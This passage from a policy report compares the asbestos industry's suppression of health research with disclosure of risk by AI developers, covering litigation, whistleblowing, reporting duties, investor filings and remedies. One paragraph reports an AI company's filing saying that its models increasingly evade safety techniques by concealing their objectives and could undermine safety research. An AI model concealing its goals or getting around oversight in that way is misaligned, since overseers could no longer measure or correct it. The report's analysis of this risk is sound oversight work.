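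A company might also use security as an excuse, describing a result as too dangerous to publish when it is mainly embarrassing. Outsiders could not tell, because the evidence would be secret. The essay calls withholding results out of self-interest "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives for it. For example, a company might hide a technique that makes models safer because critics would ask why it had not paid to use it.

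The evidence that AI companies hold back research on their own risks is weak. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, says he met resistance there to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI when he commented, said the company publishes most of its research on such risks, but that his own experience might not be typical. According to the essay, two Anthropic researchers said their company generally favours publishing safety work. The essay also says that it is speculative in places and that lack of time probably explains most unpublished work.

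Legitimate secrecy usually covers a method and leaves the conclusion public. Anthropic, for example, reported how well Mythos 5.1 designed viral DNA fragments without printing the designs. A developer needs a stronger reason to withhold the conclusion, or to withhold a method after fixing the weakness the method exploited. Someone outside the company who has seen the material can check such reasons.

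### The alarms that were wrong

People remember asbestos because the warnings about it were correct. If a factory inspector in 1898 had warned about a dust that turned out to be harmless, few people would quote her today. Anyone who learns about early warnings only from famous disasters will conclude that early warnings are nearly always right.

The European Environment Agency acknowledges this weakness in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the best-known collection of such histories. For its 14 case studies, including the one on asbestos, the agency chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood, and in every case governments had wrongly treated something as harmless. Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. Greenberg, for instance, had helped set up the first register of asbestos mesotheliomas. The agency invited industry representatives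 to submit examples of false alarms, but they produced none that it considered suitable.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then looked for false alarms among cases that other writers had described as overreactions (*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, 2007). Hansen and Tickner later published the full list of 88 cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the agency's second volume. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

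| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | Asbestos in hair dryers |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

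Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms in a list of 88 alleged ones, and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their results do show that critics of regulation often complain about rules that were justified. But four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be wrong, because the list contains only cases that somebody had called an overreaction, and a few books supplied most of them. If all 32 risks that remain unsettled proved not to exist, and governments had acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise to 36, or 41% of the list.

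The definition also excludes alarms that governments ignored. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense in a study of regulation, but an estimate of how often public warnings are right should include it.

Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the review was too quick to call risks real, because it treated some claimed statistical associations as proven causes and some deliberately cautious official assumptions as facts. The objection has some force, since the 28 risks the review counted as real include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which regulators still allow in food. Safety is also much harder to prove than harm. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance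 in its "probably not" carcinogenic category. They acknowledge that their categories involve judgement and that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The false alarm most relevant to AI is the American swine flu programme of 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. Several theories then predicted a major epidemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease, which was more common among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials rejected this idea because they feared they could not distribute the vaccine in time.

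All four false alarms depended on a large step beyond the evidence. Officials predicted what flu and a crop disease would do the following year, and they inferred the risks of saccharin and irradiated food to people from studies of animals. By 1930 the case against asbestos needed no such step, because Merewether had found the disease in workers. The gravest warnings about AI do need one, so asbestos is a misleadingly favourable precedent for them. Such a step can still be right, as it was when the United States banned ozone-destroying chemicals in aerosol sprays in 1977, years before Joe Farman discovered the hole in the ozone layer.

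Selection bias also distorts what people remember about companies. Historians can read the letters of Johns-Manville's executives because so many people fell ill and sued. A manufacturer that found a hazard early, told its customers and changed the product would have faced few lawsuits and left no famous archive. So the asbestos record shows what companies with damaging evidence can do, but not how often they do it.

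### What still follows

The history of asbestos can't tell us how dangerous AI is, or how likely any particular developer is to hide a bad result. It does show that if a seller can stop a finding from being published, the lack of published bad news is weak evidence of safety. This was true of chrysotile in 1943, whether or not the tumours Gardner found were malignant, and it also applies to an unreleased AI model, even if the model is safe.

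An honest study can still offer little reassurance, as with the wartime shipyard survey and the 2025 laboratory trial. In both cases, it is useful to ask what harm the study could have detected.

Evidence is worth collecting early even if the alarm turns out to be wrong. Warnings about saccharin led to so much research that it became one of the most thoroughly tested substances in the food supply, and that research eventually cleared it.

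## What brought the asbestos evidence into the open, and would it work for AI?

By 1964 outsiders had shown that asbestos killed people, but most of the evidence of what the companies had known became public in the 1970s, when courts made them hand over files to injured workers. A court could do this only after someone had fallen ill, usually decades after exposure. Insurers, insiders and reporting duties can in principle bring evidence out sooner, though with asbestos they mostly didn't.

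### A duty to test and warn

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. American compensation laws generally barred workers from suing their own employers, but Borel had handled other companies' products, so in October 1969 he sued eleven manufacturers. He died before the trial, and his widow took over the case.

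The jury found for the Borels, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). After earlier settlements, six companies owed only $58,534 between them, but the reasoning applied to every insulator in a similar position.

Judge John Minor Wisdom held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". Each company had to keep up with published research and test its own product as thoroughly as the danger required. Wisdom accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify its sale, but the people who handled it still had a right to decide whether to take the risk. The evidence indicated that no manufacturer had warned insulators during Borel's career, or tested how its products affected them.

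Borel's lawyers did not need a secret document to win. Judge Wisdom relied on published work, from Cooke's 1924 case to Selikoff's studies, and asked what an expert would have learned from it. Manufacturers also have a duty to test their products, so a company that never looked for dangers cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know about them. The main limit is that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it could reasonably have foreseen.

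That limit may protect AI developers less than it seems to. A company whose safety framework has a threshold for biological weapons can hardly call such misuse unforeseeable. The law is less settled on whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence.

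### The Simpson papers

After *Borel*, the number of asbestos suits grew from a handful to more than 1,000 by November 1978, according to *New Data on Asbestos Indicate Cover-Up of Effects on Workers* (Richards, 1978). Yet Ron Motley, a South Carolina lawyer, kept losing such cases. Defence lawyers persuaded juries that the companies had learned of the danger only recently, and Motley could argue only that they should have known earlier.

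Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) describes how Motley, a lawyer, obtained Sumner Simpson's papers. In 1978, in Newark, New Jersey, he found a list of exhibits from another injured worker's case, which court rules of the time had made public. The list led him to a carton of the papers, and he obtained a court order that made Raybestos-Manhattan turn them over. No judge had ordered him to keep them secret, so he gave them to other lawyers, a reporter and a member of Congress.

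One of the papers was a letter from November 1936, in which Simpson proposed that six companies pay for the Saranac research and decide afterwards "whether we wish any publication or not". He thought it would be good to inform doctors, provided the information "would not injure our companies".

In April 1978 a South Carolina jury rejected a claim against ten companies by the family of an insulation worker who had died. In August, Judge James Price read the documents and ordered a new trial because he thought they would probably change the verdict. The companies appealed. Johns-Manville's lawyer, Dennis Markusson, denied that the documents showed any effort to withhold information or suppress research, and Raybestos-Manhattan's lawyer said his company would be tried in court and not in the press.

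Reuters credits the papers with congressional hearings, new workplace safety rules and the defeat of a bill that would have made the government pay some workers' claims. The papers' role in the safety rules is doubtful, since the main American dust limits date from 1971, 1976 and 1986. The papers' effect on compensation is much clearer. Trusts that asbestos companies set up for victims have paid out more than $30 billion.

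Motley's discovery came forty-three years after Simpson's 1935 letter, though workers were already filing injury claims in the 1930s. A court exhibit, *Early Compensation Claims Filed Against Raybestos-Manhattan/Raymark*, lists twenty claims from 1933 to 1939, fourteen of them in 1939. Compensation systems generally paid for an injury regardless of what the employer had known, so the files stayed closed until people who could sue a manufacturer became ill.

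Johns-Manville had paid $5.3 million in awards and settlements by the end of 1977. In August 1982 it filed for bankruptcy, although it still had more assets than debts. It faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more, at a cost of around $2 billion. Accounting rules required it to record any probable loss it could estimate, and its consultants had just forecast how many more people would fall ill and sue.

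Bankruptcy stopped the lawsuits against Johns-Manville and the demands for documents that went with them. A trust took over the claims in 1988 but soon ran short of money, and by 2001 it was paying 5% of what it judged each claim to be worth. The threat of lawsuits is therefore a weak deterrent when the damage would cost more than a company owns.

### What AI lawsuits have forced out

In early December 2026, a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential some ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting. The February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, left eight victims dead and 27 people injured. According to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), the judge ordered the records released with most redactions removed.

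Chat records can show what a model told one person, but not whether the company knew that its models often responded the same way. In this respect, they are more like a worker's X-ray than Simpson's letters. To show what the company knew, plaintiffs need internal tests and messages, like those that school districts obtained from Meta about Project Mercury.

More plaintiffs can now ask for such material. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. The eight state suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not the product of eight independent investigations. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT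 Safety Claims*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three of the private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and the cases are at an early stage.

Discovery may eventually show what OpenAI knew about harm to its users. It is much less likely to reach evidence about the dangers that safety frameworks cover, because nobody can sue over a biological attack that hasn't happened. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company could sue, but it may prefer to settle privately.

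Even successful discovery may not inform the public. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld an order that barred a newspaper from publishing documents it had obtained in a lawsuit, and companies have routinely sought such orders since. A change to the federal rules in 2000 stopped lawyers from filing most discovery material in court, so the list that Motley found would no longer be in the court file. Reuters examined 115 of the largest mass-injury cases from the twenty years before its review and found that judges had sealed health and safety evidence in about half of them.

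Al Cortese, who lobbied for companies on these rules, told Reuters that a company's files remain private even when they become part of a public case. He also argued that secrecy protects trade secrets and prevents bad publicity. The trade-secret argument is stronger for AI than for asbestos, since an internal test might describe how to defeat a safeguard. In that case, a judge can seal the method and release the conclusion. The Tumbler Ridge order suggests that judges do not always grant secrecy when a company asks for it.

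Congress could also prevent many of these plaintiffs from suing by replacing state law with a weaker federal rule. In its policy framework, Anthropic urges Congress not to displace claims under state law when regulating catastrophic risk, although Anthropic could be the defendant in some of those cases.

### Outside researchers and insurers

The union rolls that Selikoff used were valuable because they recorded who had been exposed. Hospitals and coroners can supply outcomes for a study of chatbots and mental health, much as they did for mesothelioma, but the developer holds the record of who used which model and for how long. Volunteers could donate their chat histories, though people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

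Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but a developer may suspend their accounts or object to their methods. Bommasani and colleagues note that evaluators need permission from developers as well as access, and discuss legal protection for researchers. That protection would need rules on what people may test and how much notice they must give, or it could also cover someone looking for weaknesses to exploit.

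Insurers had both the data and a financial reason to study asbestos. By 1918 some were refusing to cover asbestos workers, which was a public warning of a sort. But once an insurer had sold cover, it shared its customer's interest in keeping claims down. Metropolitan Life insured much of the industry against workers' claims. Richards reports that New Jersey was considering whether to make employers compensate workers for asbestosis in 1934, when company lawyers asked Metropolitan Life's doctor, Anthony Lanza, to soften his survey. Lanza lowered his estimate of the damage, and New Jersey did not require compensation for another eleven years.

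Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. As with asbestos in 1918, an exclusion may mean only that insurers don't know how to price the risk. They may never offer enough cover for a catastrophe. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one.

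Anthropic might not be able to pay either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion, less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears rogue agents could do. Insurers can still help with smaller risks by demanding test results before they sell a policy, but they have no reason to publish those results.

### People on the inside

Few asbestos insiders spoke publicly while it could still have helped the workers they knew about. Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor, wrote in a 1949 study that men with early asbestosis should not be told while they could still work. He reasoned that each man could then "live and work in peace" and the company would benefit from his experience. Another official testified in 1978 that, until 1971, Johns-Manville had a policy of not telling workers about signs of asbestosis or asbestos-related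 lung cancer.

Smith said in sworn depositions in 1976 that he had warned executives about the danger to insulators 24 years earlier, in 1952, and that company doctors had proposed a caution label at about the same time. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), he explained that the company had to weigh the label against the sales it might lose. Johns-Manville added warnings in 1964. Smith also admitted that he had published scientific reports that contradicted his private warnings.

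The Philip Carey company hired an outside doctor in 1963 to look into asbestos. He reported that the industry had chosen to "ignore and deny" the link with cancer. He urged the company to put warnings on its products and predicted lawsuits if it didn't, and the company ended his contract.

California's SB 53 would protect someone in Smith's position but probably not the consultant. Its whistleblower clauses cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

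The clauses don't cover contractors, most other staff or anyone who goes to the press. They also don't cover much of what AI employees have complained about. An economist who complains that the company is withholding a gloomy forecast about jobs is not reporting a catastrophic risk, and an engineer who saw the posts on the German wiki might not have been reporting one either. Other California laws protect staff who report illegal conduct, but hiding an unwelcome finding is often legal.

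Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, including when they report dangers that existing law doesn't prohibit. Developers that sell shares to the public will also come under a 2002 law that protects staff who report fraud against shareholders.

Such laws carry risks, since an employee may misread a result or reveal something that helps an attacker. Sending reports to officials instead of newspapers reduces those risks if the officials have someone who can understand the reports. Legal protection also can't restore a career in a small industry, and many AI employees own shares that would lose value if people believed their warnings.

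### Reporting a finding before anyone is hurt

When Gardner told Johns-Manville about the mouse tumours in 1943, neither had to tell the government. American chemical companies have had to report such findings since 1977 under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical. If a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately, unless it knows that EPA already has the information. Under EPA's guidance, companies have 30 days to report and must not wait for conclusive evidence.

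Gardner's result would almost certainly have qualified. The lack of a control group gave his sponsors a respectable reason to keep the tumours out of a scientific paper, but it would not have excused them from reporting. The public could probably have read the report, because the act limits a company's power to claim a health study is confidential.

Companies have not always obeyed the reporting duty. In the early 1990s EPA offered reduced penalties to those that searched their files for anything they should have reported, and received roughly 10,000 studies and reports. DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. EPA found out twenty years later from a lawyer who was suing the company. DuPont paid $16.5 million in 2005 to settle this and other charges, without admitting it had broken the law. So EPA still depended on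 legal discovery to catch a company that ignored the duty.

AI developers have no close equivalent. SB 53 makes them report certain incidents, but a worrying test result may reach California only in a summary that the developer writes. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body, wants information-sharing and reporting schemes to be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". This is reasonable because developers run huge numbers of tests, and an agency that received every alarming transcript would struggle to find the important ones. But a duty to report only after an incident has occurred would not have covered Gardner's mouse results.

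A narrower version of section 8(e) might avoid the flood of reports. It could require a developer to report any result that gives reasonable grounds to think that a model has reached one of the developer's own thresholds, or that a safety claim the developer has published is wrong. Security concerns need not prevent this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper on models that companies use in-house, suggests publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details only to trusted third parties.

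The more serious objection is that a duty to report risks gives companies a reason not to look for them. Section 8(e) applies to information that a company has obtained, so a company that runs no tests has nothing to report. *Borel* imposed a duty to test, but a court could enforce it only after someone was injured. A reporting rule therefore needs to be combined with a testing rule. The European Union requires testing for the most powerful models, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe the assessments they choose to do.

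### What investors are told

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe what could go wrong, and investors can sue if the registration document leaves out something important. Anthropic filed its document, an S-1, on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's.

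The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is not very informative, because a company can get into trouble for warning too little but rarely for warning too much. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Some of what Anthropic told investors is more useful. It said that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company also called its safeguards "incomplete" and said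 its most capable models could give meaningful help to people developing biological and other weapons. These statements differ sharply from the reassurance that asbestos companies gave their customers.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, and complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to people who aren't investors, and wants a second prospectus for the public. In September, a departing researcher accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and the company replied that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks" (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

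Chakravorti's complaint is about the document's purpose. Anthropic warns, for example, that its models could develop too fast for its safety measures, and explains that this could hurt its business. The company would not have to disclose a harm that fell entirely on other people and cost it nothing.

Investor disclosure does have one advantage over the lawsuits that exposed the asbestos industry. Shareholders can lose money the day a hidden problem becomes public, so they may be able to sue and demand internal documents without waiting for anyone to fall ill. That would make it riskier for a listed developer to withhold a discovery like the German wiki for eleven weeks.

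OpenAI is still private, though, and has put off selling shares. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes reversing 2012 changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting. It also proposes that companies report the material effects of their AI rather than abstract capabilities. Such reporting would work better for present harms than for the dangers in safety frameworks, many of which are still only capabilities.

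### Which remedies would have changed Saranac?

Ezell and Bucknall propose seven kinds of remedy for companies that distort or conceal evidence about risk. One way to test these remedies is to ask how each would have affected Gardner's mouse experiment and the larger one that followed. The answers in the table are this report's judgements, not findings from their paper.

| Remedy | Likely effect at Saranac | Main objection for AI |
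|---|---|---|
| Better scientific oversight, such as registering studies in advance | Would have exposed the silence about the second experiment | Test details could leak into a model's training data |
| Changes to liability and immunity | Little, since few workers could sue manufacturers before 1973 | Fear of lawsuits may discourage testing |
| Risk assessment by outsiders | Large, if someone else had paid | Outsiders need access to secret models |
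| Limits on confidentiality | Would have allowed the tumours into the 1951 paper | Some details would help attackers |
| Protection for people who report risks | Might have helped Schepers, but Gardner still needed the sponsors' money | Staff may be mistaken or reveal secrets |
| Wider legal privileges, such as protecting a company's own risk studies from use in court | Might have made the sponsors less afraid of cancer research | Could hide the next Simpson papers |
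| Compulsory experiments | Would have forced someone to repeat Gardner's work | Regulators would have to know which tests are worth running |

The most obvious remedy is to ban sponsors from vetoing publication. Without a veto, the paragraph on tumours would probably not have been cut at the lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom. But Gardner might still have waited to publish in 1943, because he wanted to do a better experiment first. Vorwald didn't publish the second experiment even when he was free to, so a ban wouldn't have changed that. The companies might also have refused to pay for research they couldn't control, and then the mouse experiments would not have been done.

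AI developers need some power to remove dangerous details from an outsider's report, so a complete ban on cuts would go too far. A workable rule would let them object only on grounds of security or confidentiality, set a deadline for objections, and make every cut visible. Parts of this already happen voluntarily. METR is allowed to say when Anthropic has redacted its work, and the contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report marks one appendix as redacted.

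Registration would have helped most with the second experiment, which was meant to find out whether chrysotile caused cancer. A public entry from 1951 would have prompted somebody to ask for the answer. Registration would have helped less with Gardner's original study, which he designed to investigate scarring. It also doesn't guarantee publication. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to post their results, but some still post them late or not at all.

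Before testing a model, an AI developer could register its tests and the results that would make it decide the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did not specify such results for its biology decision on Mythos 5.1. To keep the tests out of training data, a developer could file the full plan with a regulator and publish it later.

Funding from outside the companies would probably have made the largest difference. A grant from the National Cancer Institute would have paid for the controls Gardner lacked, and the companies would have had no contractual control over the results. The experiment might still have failed, or ended when he died in 1946, but a positive result would have been much harder to dismiss than his finding in nine of eleven mice.

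Paying AI evaluators from public funds, or from a levy on developers, would remove one reason to please the company they are testing, but it would not give them access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that evaluations are expensive and often depend on privileged access, and that there is little agreement on what outside assessors should examine or how they should disclose the results. METR already does at least some of its reviews without Anthropic's money, but it still needs Anthropic's permission. A law would have to provide access as well as funding. It should also provide more than one funder, because the institute that turned Gardner down in 1944 was a public body with no financial stake in asbestos.
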